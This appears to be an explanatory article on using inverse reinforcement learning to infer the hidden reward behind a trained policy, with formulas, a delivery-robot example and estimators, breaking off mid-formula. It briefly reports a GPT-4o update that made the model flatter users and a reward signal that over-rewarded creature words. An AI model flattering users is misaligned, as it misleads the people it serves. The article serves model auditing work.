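# Inferring a Trained Policy's Hidden Reward from Its Behaviour with Inverse Reinforcement Learning

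## What does it mean to infer the reward behind a trained policy?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function that would explain an agent's behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer supplies the reward function, which gives a numerical score to what the agent does, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent until its scores are high. Researchers first posed the inverse problem for people and animals, which have no written reward function. An AI system trained with reinforcement learning does have one, but users and outside auditors rarely see it, and even the developers can misjudge which behaviour it rewards.

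OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes such a misjudgement. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's language models kept using goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors, which anyone with a ChatGPT account could observe. After that model's launch, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52%. Some months later, staff noticed that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", roughly 78 times as many per response as everywhere else. Staff then compared how the reward signals scored training outputs with and without creature words on the same task. The signal they had designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the outputs with creature words higher, doing so in 76.2% of the datasets they audited.

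That last step required access to the reward signals. Someone outside the company, with only samples, would have had to infer from the excess of creature words that something in training probably rewarded them. They would also have had to work out how large that reward was compared with the reward for a correct answer, and whether it was for goblins specifically or for playfulness, which mentioning goblins is one way to express. IRL tries to turn questions like these into estimation problems. Even access to the reward does not always answer them, because in reinforcement learning from human feedback the reward is often itself a neural network that developers have fitted to people's judgements of responses. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) describes the opacity of such learned rewards as a key limitation of the method and IRL as one way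 to probe them.

### Policies, trajectories and returns

Most work on the problem describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states $S$ and a set of actions $A$. A transition function $\tau(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. A distribution $\mu_0$ gives the starting state, a reward function $R(s, a, s')$ assigns a number to each step, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 reduces the weight of later rewards. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) uses the example of a car merging onto a freeway. The state would contain the positions and speeds of nearby cars, and the actions would be braking and various degrees of acceleration. A hand-written reward might be +1 for an action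 that narrows the difference in speed between the merging car and the traffic, and −1 for one that widens it.

A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. For trained agents it is usually a neural network. Running the policy produces a trajectory, $\xi = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots)$. The return of a trajectory is its discounted total reward,

$$G(\xi) = R(s_0, a_0, s_1) + \gamma R(s_1, a_1, s_2) + \gamma^2 R(s_2, a_2, s_3) + \cdots,$$

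and training pushes the policy towards a high expected return, $J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \pi}[G(\xi)]$.

One way to fit a language model into this scheme is to treat each token, a word or piece of a word, as an action. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) does this. The state is the text so far, and the transition appends the chosen token to it. From "The color of the sky", the action "is" leads to "The color of the sky is", and the action "blue" then completes the sentence. Generation stops at an end marker or a length limit. Unlike in most physical environments, the dynamics are deterministic and fully known, so the reward is the only unknown part of the specification. The discount factor determines how strongly shorter answers are preferred. At $\gamma = 1$, a correct answer of 300,000 tokens is worth as much as a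 correct answer of 300. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that arrives with the 300th token is worth about 0.05 at the start, and one that arrives with the 300,000th is worth practically nothing.

The alternative is to treat the whole response as a single action. The state is the prompt $x$, the action is the response $y$, and the episode ends after that action, so the return is just $R(x, y)$ and $\gamma$ has no effect. This is close to how companies describe their training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which followed an update that had made GPT-4o flatter its users, describes a process in which the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals from several sources rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely. OpenAI believed that its changes, including a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had together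 weakened the primary signal that limited flattery. The unknown in that case was therefore the relative weights of the signals as much as which signals were present.

The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, $\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before the $t$-th. Anyone who knows the token probabilities can therefore compute the probability of the response.

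### The inverse problem and its two uses

The problem goes back to Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. The task is to find the reward an agent is optimising, given records of its behaviour in varied circumstances, records of its sensory inputs and a model of its environment. According to the entry on the subject at LessWrong, a web forum where much AI safety work appears, one of Russell's motives was that humans and animals have no directly visible reward function.

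Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the problem its MDP form in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The observer knows the states, actions and transitions but lacks $R$. He has either the complete policy or, more realistically, a finite set of trajectories, and he looks for a reward under which the observed policy is optimal. (Usually a great many qualify, as Ng and Russell already knew.)

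They named two uses for a solution, which differ in what counts as success. One is to copy a skill. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng used the example of driving, where a driver trades off several goals at once and it is hard to write down exactly how. They assumed that the expert maximises a weighted sum of known features, and built an algorithm that learns the task from demonstrations.

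One reason to infer a reward, rather than use supervised learning to fit a policy directly to the demonstrated actions, is that rewards transfer better than policies. Arora and Doshi attribute this argument to Russell. A small change in the environment, such as a different level of noise in the transitions, can make a copied policy useless, while the reward still applies and can be used to train a new policy. In an early success, researchers learned an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features and then used them to train a remote-controlled helicopter. The largest published application known to Rawat and Rust (*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) is a route-preference model for Google Maps with 360 million parameters. Its developers fitted it to 110 million trips, and it improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

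For this purpose, a reward that produces good routes is good enough, even if it is wrong. One common error measure is the difference between the value of the expert's policy and the value of the copied policy, both computed under the true reward. Arora and Doshi note that this error can be zero even when the two policies differ, provided both are optimal. The measure does not require the inferred reward to resemble the true one.

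The other use is to understand what the agent is trying to achieve, in which case the inferred reward is itself the desired result. Skalse and Abate (2024) focus mainly on this use in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and stress that it requires the inferred preferences to match the real ones as closely as possible. Auditing a trained model is an example of this use. Building a second chatbot that flatters exactly as well as the first would not tell an auditor why the first one flatters.

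### Three things that "the reward" can mean

Someone who asks for "the reward" of a trained policy may have any of three different objects in mind.

The *training reward* is the function that the training code actually computed during a particular run. In the goblin case, it combined several signals. One of them gave too much reward for mentioning creatures, and OpenAI applied that signal only in the Nerdy condition.

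A *rationalising reward* is any reward function that yields the observed policy under some assumption about how rewards give rise to behaviour. A single policy often has many such rewards. If the agent is assumed to behave optimally, a reward of zero everywhere rationalises every policy, because it makes no action worse than any other. Some researchers accept this and aim to recover the entire set of plausible rewards, an aim that *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) distinguishes from matching behaviour. An IRL method that reports a single reward uses some further criterion to select it from the set.

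An *internal goal* would be something represented in the network's activations that its choice of action depends on. Whether a given network has one is an open empirical question. A policy might just as well rely on many narrow habits.

Behaviour alone is direct evidence about rationalising rewards. To infer the training reward, an observer must also assume how training turned reward into behaviour, and trained policies do not always pursue their training reward. For example, goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it, although the Nerdy reward was never applied without the prompt. OpenAI attributes this to transfer, perhaps reinforced when developers reused the model's own outputs as examples for later training. An IRL method run on ordinary conversations would have assigned creature words a positive reward. That would fairly describe the policy,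 but not how the Nerdy signal scored those conversations.

An internal goal is harder to infer. Two networks can give identical action probabilities on every input but compute them differently, and no number of samples will distinguish them without an examination of their internals. Behaviour can still make some accounts of an internal goal hard to maintain. If an agent takes long detours to pick up coins whenever they are present, the claim that its only goal is speed needs many extra assumptions.

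### Three standard behavioural models

A behavioural model is an assumption that links a reward to a policy. Skalse and Abate treat three such models as standard because most current IRL algorithms use one of them.

The oldest is *optimality*. Let $Q^*(s, a)$ be the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible from then on:

$$Q^*(s, a) = \sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s, a)\,\Big(R(s, a, s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s', a')\Big).$$

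An optimal policy gives positive probability only to the best actions:

$$\pi(a \mid s) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; a \in \arg\max_{a'} Q^*(s, a').$$

If the agent takes even one action by mistake, this model rules out every reward under which that action is suboptimal, including the one the agent was actually pursuing.

*Boltzmann rationality* allows for slips and makes costly ones rarer than cheap ones:

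$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\left(\lambda Q^*(s, a)\right)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\left(\lambda Q^*(s, a')\right)}.$$

The number $\lambda > 0$, which many papers write as $\beta$, sets how strongly the agent favours higher-value actions. When $\lambda$ is near zero, the agent picks almost at random, and as $\lambda$ grows, its behaviour approaches optimality. With $\lambda = 2$, an action whose value is higher by 1 is about 7.4 times as likely as the alternative. How often the agent chooses each action therefore indicates how strongly it prefers one to another, whereas optimal behaviour would reveal only which one it prefers.

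*Maximum causal entropy* builds the randomness into the objective. The agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Big(R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) + \alpha H(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))\Big)\right],$$

where $H$ is Shannon entropy, a measure of how spread out the policy's choices are, and $\alpha > 0$ says how much spread is worth in units of reward. The solution is again an exponential formula,

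$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\left(Q^S_\alpha(s, a)/\alpha\right)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\left(Q^S_\alpha(s, a')/\alpha\right)},$$

but with a "soft" value in place of $Q^*$:

$$Q^S_\alpha(s, a) = \sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s, a)\,\Big(R(s, a, s') + \gamma V^S_\alpha(s')\Big), \quad \text{where} \quad V^S_\alpha(s') = \alpha \log \sum_{a'} e^{Q^S_\alpha(s', a')/\alpha}.$$

The last two models are equivalent in a one-step problem, with $\lambda = 1/\alpha$, but can give different action probabilities over several steps. Suppose an agent chooses between two doors. The left door leads to one exit worth 1, the right door leads to two exits worth 1 each, and there is no discounting. The best achievable return is 1 either way, so a Boltzmann-rational agent chooses each door half the time. The soft value of the right door is $1 + \alpha \log 2$, because the agent can randomise again between the two exits, so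 a maximum-entropy agent goes right two times in three, whatever $\alpha$ is. An observer who saw this two-to-one split and assumed Boltzmann rationality would conclude that the exits on the right are worth more.

These formulas are rough hypotheses about how humans behave. Skalse and Abate defend the entropy term as a model of bounded rationality. For example, a traveller who might miss a connection has reason to prefer a direct train, even if changing trains is slightly faster when all goes well. With an artificial agent, the entropy term can be an actual part of the training objective. Rawat and Rust describe soft Q-learning, a training algorithm that adds an entropy term to the reward so that the agent keeps exploring. An auditor who knows that a developer used this algorithm knows that the developer chose maximum causal entropy as the objective.

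### The closed form for a KL-regularised policy

Developers who train language models on a reward commonly add a different term. They start from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model as it stood before reward training, and charge the new policy for moving away from it. The charge is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. With whole responses as actions, the objective for a prompt $x$ is

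$$\max_\pi \; \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, R(x, y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\beta > 0$ is the price of departure. This problem has an exact solution, and it takes only a few lines to find.

Pull out a factor of $-\beta$ and move the reward inside the logarithm. The objective becomes

$$-\beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \exp\left(R(x, y)/\beta\right)}.$$

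The denominator is almost a probability distribution, except that it need not sum to 1. Call its sum $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \exp(R(x, y)/\beta)$ and define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(\frac{R(x, y)}{\beta}\right).$$

With this substitution, the objective becomes $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The second is never positive and reaches zero only at $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. The ideal trained policy is the reference policy with every response's probability scaled up or down by the exponential of its reward over $\beta$.

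Taking logarithms gives the inverse direction:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = R(x, y) - \beta \log Z(x).$$

The logarithm on the left is the log-ratio of the response. $Z(x)$ is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it cancels when an auditor compares two of them. The difference in their rewards is therefore $\beta$ times the difference in their log-ratios.

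Suppose the reference model gives a plain answer with probability 0.9 and a goblin answer with probability 0.1, the reward is 1 higher for the goblin answer, and $\beta = 0.5$. The formula then gives the goblin answer a probability of about 0.45 after training. To recover the reward difference, an auditor compares the log-ratios, which are about 1.51 for the goblin answer and −0.49 for the plain one. They differ by 2, and multiplying by $\beta$ gives the original difference of 1. An auditor who did not know $\beta$ would learn only that the difference is $2\beta$. The trained model still prefers the plain answer, 55 to 45, because the reference model strongly preferred it. Without the reference model for comparison, the auditor would wrongly infer that the reward favours the plain answer.

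The maximum causal entropy model is closely related to the KL-regularised one. If the reference policy is uniform over a finite set of responses, the KL penalty equals a constant minus the trained policy's entropy, and the one-step versions of the two models are the same with $\alpha = \beta$. The closed form assumes that training reached the optimum, which a real run with a finite number of updates may not do. It also can't be used to infer the rewards of responses to which the reference policy gives zero probability, because their probability stays at zero however high their reward.

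### What an auditor has that a student of humans lacks

People who study human preferences work with whatever records exist. Arora and Doshi describe the usual input as a small, finite set of trajectories. Rawat and Rust give an example from economics. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and the rate had varied so little that economists could learn little from past data about the effect of a lower rate. They had to estimate car buyers' preferences under the existing tax and simulate the alternatives.

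An auditor can experiment on a trained policy. She can send the same prompt ten thousand times to a model that keeps no memory between prompts, or restart a simulated robot from the same position. She can stop a trajectory halfway, change one thing and let it continue. She can also choose situations in which two candidate rewards predict different behaviour. Amin, Jiang and Singh study a related setting for human preferences, which they call repeated IRL. An agent performs a sequence of tasks for a person and receives a demonstration each time its behaviour surprises the person. The formal problem includes how the tasks are chosen.

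She often has the reference policy too, for instance when a developer publishes a model's weights from both before and after reward training. She may also know the training algorithm, which helps her model how the reward led to the policy. The corresponding step, from preferences to behaviour, is the weakest part of inferring what humans want. Skalse and Abate remark that a complete account of that step would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and psychology. For a trained network, the account starts with an objective that someone wrote down.

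An auditor inside the company may have all of this, but an outsider with a chat window sees only text, without probabilities. A 300-token response will almost never come up twice, so she can't estimate its probability by counting repeats, and therefore can't calculate the log-ratio. She can estimate averages over many responses, such as their length or how often they mention goblins, but if a behaviour occurs only once in a thousand responses, estimating its rate to within about 10% takes on the order of 100,000 samples.

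## How can an unknown reward be written as a mixture of candidate components?

Averages over many runs, which even an outsider can estimate, are enough to work out a policy's expected return if the reward is a weighted sum of the quantities averaged. Most IRL work assumes that it is. The analyst lists candidate components $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_K$, measurable quantities that the hidden reward may contain, and gives each a weight:

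$$R(s, a, s') = \sum_k w_k\, \phi_k(s, a, s').$$

She can compute the components for any step of any trajectory, so she only has to find the $K$ weights instead of an entire unknown function. The reward increases with a component if its weight is positive and decreases if its weight is negative.

Substituting the sum into the expected return gives

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \sum_k w_k \phi_k(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\Big] = \sum_k w_k\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi_k(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\Big] = w \cdot \mu(\pi).$$

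The weights are the same at every step of every trajectory, so they can move outside the expectation. The policy's expected return is then a weighted sum of the feature expectations $\mu_k(\pi)$, each of which is the average discounted total of component $k$ over the policy's trajectories. Abbeel and Ng built their 2004 algorithm on this identity. Two policies with the same feature expectations earn the same expected return whatever the weights are, so a learner can match an expert's return without ever finding out the reward.

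The linear form allows a wide range of rewards because a component can be any function of the step, such as the square of a speed or a yes/no flag. Abbeel and Ng point out that one component per state-action pair would cover every possible reward. However, the form fixes the rate of exchange between components. If a delivery is worth six steps on a dry day, it is also worth six steps in the rain, unless the analyst adds a component for steps taken in the rain.

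Two demonstrations can have the same feature expectation for a component even though the algorithm gives that component very different weights. One of Abbeel and Ng's experiments used a driving simulator, with fifteen hand-written components for the car's lane and its distance from the nearest car ahead or behind. In one two-minute demonstration, the driver kept to the middle lane and ignored all other cars. In another, he drove off-road on the right and swerved back to hit cars in the right lane. The feature expectation for collisions was 0.06 both times. For the demonstration in which he tried to hit cars, the algorithm gave collisions a weight of 0.108, the largest of the six weights that Abbeel and Ng published for that style. For the one in which he ignored them, it gave collisions 0.009 and the middle lane 0.81. The weights fit what the driver meant to do, though Abbeel and Ng warn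 that their theory guarantees nothing about any particular set of weights.

### A delivery robot with three routes

In a small example, a robot can take one of three routes, and the analyst records whether it delivered its parcel, how many steps it took and how many coins it picked up. The weights are 2.79 for a delivery, −0.50 for each step and 0.31 for each coin, with no discounting.

| Route | Delivered | Steps | Coins | Reward | exp(reward) | Predicted share |
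|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0.79 | 2.20 | 60% |
| B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 0.10 | 1.11 | 30% |
| C | 0 | 2 | 0 | −1.00 | 0.37 | 10% |

Route B, for example, earns 2.79 − 6 × 0.50 + 0.31 = 0.10. The predicted shares come from the Boltzmann model with $\lambda = 1$, where each whole route counts as one action and its probability is proportional to the exponential of its reward. The exponentials add up to about 3.68, and dividing each by that total gives the last column.

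A delivery is worth about 5.6 steps to this robot and a coin about 0.6 of a step, so the two-step detour for the coin on route B lowers its return. The robot still takes route B 30% of the time because the behavioural model allows for inferior choices. The feature expectations at these shares are 0.9 deliveries, 4.4 steps and 0.3 coins. Multiplying them by the weights and adding the results gives an expected return of about 0.40, the same as averaging the three rewards directly.

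### Weighted sums, beliefs and switching

All three components of the robot's reward count at once on every run. Researchers also use "mixture" to describe an observer's uncertainty about which reward is right, and to describe behaviour that several rewards produced. The formulas look alike because each assigns numbers to rewards, but they make different predictions.

Some methods force the weights in a sum to be non-negative and to add up to 1, like probabilities. Such a reward can't penalize a component unless the analyst also lists its negative. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) tested this restriction on synthetic users who often wanted opposite things from a chatbot. With a single component, non-negative weights predicted the users' choices 51% of the time, about chance, while weights of either sign reached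 89%. The restricted method needed a second component to match that accuracy.

A *belief over rewards* describes the observer's uncertainty about the reward. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) study a robot that learns from a person how to carry a mug of coffee. The person has carefully kept the mug away from a laptop but has paid little attention to its distance from people. The robot therefore holds a probability distribution over weight vectors that is narrow for the laptop weight and wide for the people weight. More data should narrow the distribution, but it doesn't change the person's actual weights.

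Averaging over such a belief produces another weighted sum, which the observer may be sure is wrong. Suppose an auditor thinks a coin is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1 to the delivery robot. The average is 0, which would make the robot indifferent to coins. If it had to choose between two routes that differed only in whether they had a coin, it would take the route with the coin 50 times in a hundred. It would take that route about 73 times in a hundred if the coin were worth +1, and about 27 times if it were worth −1.

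The remaining case is behaviour from more than one reward. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *LiMIIRL*, define *multiple-intent IRL* as the search for a set of reward functions that explains demonstrations with different, unlabelled intents. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, give each type of demonstrator $j$ its own weight vector $w_j$ and a share $p_j$ of the population. Leaving aside the hard constraints that they infer at the same time, the probability of a trajectory is

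$$P(\xi) = \sum_j p_j\, \frac{\exp(w_j \cdot \phi(\xi))}{Z(w_j)},$$

where $\phi(\xi)$ holds the component totals along the trajectory and $Z(w_j)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The sum over types stands outside the exponential, whereas in a single mixed reward all the adding happens inside it. Shah and colleagues tested the method on twenty shuffled routes across a small grid, ten from an agent whose reward favoured grass and ten from one whose reward favoured rocks.

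The difference matters because pooled records can hide it. A fleet would have the same route shares and feature expectations as the single noisy robot above if 60% of its robots always took route A, 30% always took B and 10% always took C, each following its own reward. An analyst who pooled the fleet's records would fit one reward with a small positive weight on coins, although 70% of the robots never pick one up. Watching one robot for a week would distinguish the two cases.

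Rewards can also change within a run. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) uses a small recurrent network to estimate which of several rewards is in force at each step. The researchers applied it to ten thirsty mice exploring a dark labyrinth, where water was available at most once every 90 seconds. With three rewards, the method separated seeking water, going home and exploring, and it predicted held-out behaviour better than an earlier switching method. The fit kept improving as the researchers allowed more rewards, though only slightly from the fourth on, so the number three reflects their choice of where to stop as much as the mice's behaviour. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (Wang, Ke and colleagues, 2025) avoids counting separate rewards by letting the weights change smoothly over time.

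Explaining a trained policy's behaviour might take several rewards because its developers used several. For example, OpenAI's signal for the Nerdy style applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present. An analyst who can see the trigger can keep a single reward and add a component, "creature words under a Nerdy prompt". She needs a switching model only when the trigger is hidden.

Extra rewards do not always improve predictions. Eldagla and colleagues split each person's weights into a part shared by everyone and a personal deviation, then fitted both to real judgements of chatbot responses. Removing the personal part changed prediction accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. On synthetic users with planted differences, a user's own weights were 40 points more accurate than another user's, so the method can detect strong differences. It may still miss weak ones, or preferences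 that the components can't express.

### Where the components come from

*Hand-written components* are the easiest to read, because anyone can understand a weight on steps or collisions. But somebody has to think of them again for every new task, a drawback criticized in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022). A smaller set of components does make the reward easier to identify, as Rolland, Viano and colleagues show in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Similarly, in a grid divided into 64 regions, Abbeel and Ng's algorithm needed fewer demonstrations when they specified in advance which regions carried any reward.

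Listing every imaginable component is therefore risky. Merker and colleagues warn that components irrelevant to the task pick up weight from chance correlations in the data. If the mug happened to pass close to an apple in most demonstrations, the robot may infer a reward for being near apples. They ask a language model which components look irrelevant to the task and hold those weights near zero, while leaving open the weights that the person neglected. In simulation, this beat the standard starting belief by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. The method relies on the language model's judgement of what matters, so an auditor looking for a reward that nobody intended should be wary of it.

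*Existing reward models* can serve as components for text, where "helpful" or "harmless" has no simple formula. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) writes each user's reward for a response as a weighted sum of learned base rewards. The closed form for KL-regularised training makes such sums particularly convenient. Suppose several models started from the same reference policy, and each is the exact optimum for its own reward $r_k$ at the same $\beta$. Write $\ell_k(x, y)$ for the log-ratio of model $k$. The optimal policy for the reward $\sum_k \alpha_k r_k$ then has the log-ratio

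$$\ell^*(x, y) = \sum_k \alpha_k\, \ell_k(x, y) - c(x),$$

where $c(x)$ is the same for every response to a given prompt. A weighted sum of rewards becomes a weighted sum of log-ratios, which amounts to a weighted product of policies. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, use this to predict what training on a new reward would produce without doing the training. It also means that an analyst who has the trained models but not their rewards can use the log-ratios as components instead. Hamidieh and colleagues add a coverage score, the fraction of the variation in a new reward that the available log-ratios explain on fresh samples. A low score warns that something is missing from the list.

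These components overlap more than you would expect from their names. When Hamidieh and colleagues trained twenty small models on twenty different rewards, such as formality and vocabulary diversity, the log-ratios varied along only about half as many effective directions as the rewards did. Different rewards had affected behaviour in similar ways, which makes them harder to tell apart afterwards. Reward models also inherit biases from the language models on which developers build them. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares reward models built on Llama with ones built on Gemma, and finds that they split between agency and communion in the same way as the underlying models. The weight given to a "helpfulness" model therefore partly applies to this inherited leaning.

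*A network's own embeddings* can serve as the components, so the analyst doesn't have to name any in advance. An embedding is the list of numbers with which a network represents a text internally. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) uses a language model's hidden representation as the components and fits a linear layer that turns it into a reward. Eldagla and colleagues used embeddings of 4,096 numbers each, and a reward fitted to that many numbers can easily memorise its training data. On real preferences, the older method they tested was right on 99.5% of its training comparisons but only 61% of new ones. Their own method, which penalises large weights, was right on 72.5% and 67% respectively.

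The result is even harder to interpret. Eldagla and colleagues compress the embedding into a few weighted reward directions, but one can rotate or stretch those directions and adjust the weights to compensate without changing any prediction, so only the total reward is meaningful, not the individual directions. A natural next step is to compare the total with directions for known concepts. However, they found that the concept directions varied with the language model that had written the example texts, and by more than the similarities they were trying to measure.

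*Short programs* can serve as readable components that nobody has to write by hand. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to propose reward functions as Python code. A program can't be adjusted in small, continuous steps, so the method searches by trial and revision, averaging about 2,000 language-model calls per task in simulated robotics.

### When a true component is missing

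Suppose the auditor of the delivery robot does not think of coins and fits weights only for deliveries and steps to the observed route shares of 60%, 30% and 10%. Route A is twice as common as B, and the only difference she sees between them is two steps, so she gives each step a weight of $-\tfrac{1}{2}\log 2$, or about −0.35. From the comparison with route C, she then infers a weight of about 2.48 for a delivery. The true weights were −0.50 for a step and 2.79 for a delivery.

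Her reward reproduces the observed shares exactly. On these three routes, the number of coins equals half the number of steps, minus the deliveries, minus 1, so the two components she listed can replace the one she forgot. The step weight rose by half of the coin's 0.31, which made the penalty per step look smaller, and the delivery weight fell by the full 0.31. The constant affects every route equally, so it doesn't change the shares. When a component is missing, its weight shifts to whatever correlates with it. A reward for playfulness could be mistaken for a reward for goblins in the same way.

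*Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) gives an example of how badly a learner can do when it observes too few of the features that determine the reward. Five cells in a row have rewards proportional to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. An expert moves to the right-hand end and alternates between the two best cells. A learner that observes only whether the agent is in the middle cell can match the expert's feature expectations perfectly by moving left and alternating between the two worst.

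Their measure of the danger, the *teaching risk*, is found by scaling the true weight vector to length 1 and taking the length of the part that lies in directions the learner can't see. If two policies look the same to the learner, their true returns differ by at most the teaching risk times the distance between their full feature expectations. In the five-cell example the risk is 1, the maximum, because all the reward is in cells the learner can't tell apart. For the robot without coins it is 0.31/2.85, or about 0.11.

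So a learner who wanted only to copy the robot would lose little. Abbeel and Ng give a similar guarantee: if the listed components can match the true reward to within a small error in every state, the copied policy is worse than the expert by at most an amount proportional to that error. Neither result guarantees that the inferred weights are accurate. The auditor's estimate of the step cost is off by nearly a third, and she doesn't know that the robot collects coins.

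Poor fit sometimes reveals that a component is missing. Haug and colleagues prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, whenever the teaching risk is above zero, a policy that is optimal under the true reward looks suboptimal under every reward the learner can write down. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) uses this kind of signal by having a robot ask a person to teach it a new component when its estimate of how well its current ones explain the person's behaviour falls below a threshold. This check would never detect the omission in the delivery robot's case, because the fit is perfect. Adding coins to the list would not determine the weights either, since both sets of weights predict the same three shares, but it would suggest an experiment. If the auditor takes the coin off route B, the true weights predict that the route's share will fall from 30%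 to 24%, while the weights she fitted without coins predict no change.

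## How are the weights estimated from trajectories?

The delivery robot example gave the weights. An analyst who has only the robot's runs and a list of reward components has to find weights that would explain the runs. Most estimators start with a guess at the weights, work out which policy those weights would produce (the *forward problem*), compare that policy with the observed one, and revise the guess. Estimators differ in what they assume about the agent and in what counts as a good match.

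### Maximum margin

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* starts from the assumption that the observed policy is optimal. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives what this implies when the reward depends only on the state. For every state $s$ and every alternative action $a$,

$$\sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s, \pi(s))\, V^\pi(s') \;\geq\; \sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s, a)\, V^\pi(s'),$$

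where $V^\pi(s')$ is the expected return from following the observed policy from $s'$ onwards. In words, the observed action must lead, on average, to next states at least as valuable as those that any other action leads to. $V^\pi$ is a linear function of the unknown rewards, so these conditions are linear inequalities, which standard software can search. A reward of zero everywhere still qualifies, so Ng and Russell chose the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin.

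This method fails on the delivery robot. The robot takes all three routes, so all three must be optimal and therefore have equal returns. Weights of 2 for a delivery, −1 for a step and 2 for a coin give every route a return of −2, but the margin is then zero, and the method doesn't use the 60/30/10 split.

Abbeel and Ng dropped the requirement that the expert be optimal and looked only for a policy with the same feature expectations. Their algorithm runs in a loop:

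1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, as a vector of length at most 1, under which the expert's return exceeds the return of every policy found so far by the largest possible margin.
3. Stop if that margin is below a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

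In a simpler version, the projection method, the weights in step 2 are the gap between the expert's feature expectations and those of the closest mixture of policies constructed so far. In the robot's example, the first policy takes each route a third of the time, and the gap is (0.233, 0.4, −0.033) for deliveries, steps and coins. Route B has the most steps and is best under those weights. After "always B" is added to the collection, the gap is (0.17, 0.02, −0.16) and route A is best. The third gap is (0.10, 0.12, −0.04), and route B is best again. If the loop continues, the mixture approaches 60/30/10, and a copy that picks one of the collected policies at random before each run will behave just like the robot.

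The weights are much less useful. They describe the remaining error, so they shrink and change direction from round to round. In all three rounds above, the weight on steps is positive, although the robot's true step weight is −0.50. An auditor who stopped the loop and read the latest weights would wrongly conclude that the robot is rewarded for taking steps.

The method is guaranteed to copy the demonstrated behaviour to within a chosen tolerance, and the number of rounds it needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of components. Abbeel and Ng also give a formula for a sufficient number of demonstrations. With three components, $\gamma = 0.9$, a tolerance of a tenth of the largest possible return and 95% confidence, it gives about 2,900 trajectories.

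### Maximum entropy

Many different mixtures of routes can match a given set of feature expectations, and Abbeel and Ng's loop returns whichever it happens to reach. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a rule for choosing among them: take the distribution over trajectories with the highest entropy, because it shows no preference beyond what the matching requires. In an environment without randomness, that distribution has the form

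$$P(\xi \mid w) = \frac{\exp\left(w \cdot \phi(\xi)\right)}{Z(w)}, \qquad Z(w) = \sum_{\xi} \exp\left(w \cdot \phi(\xi)\right),$$

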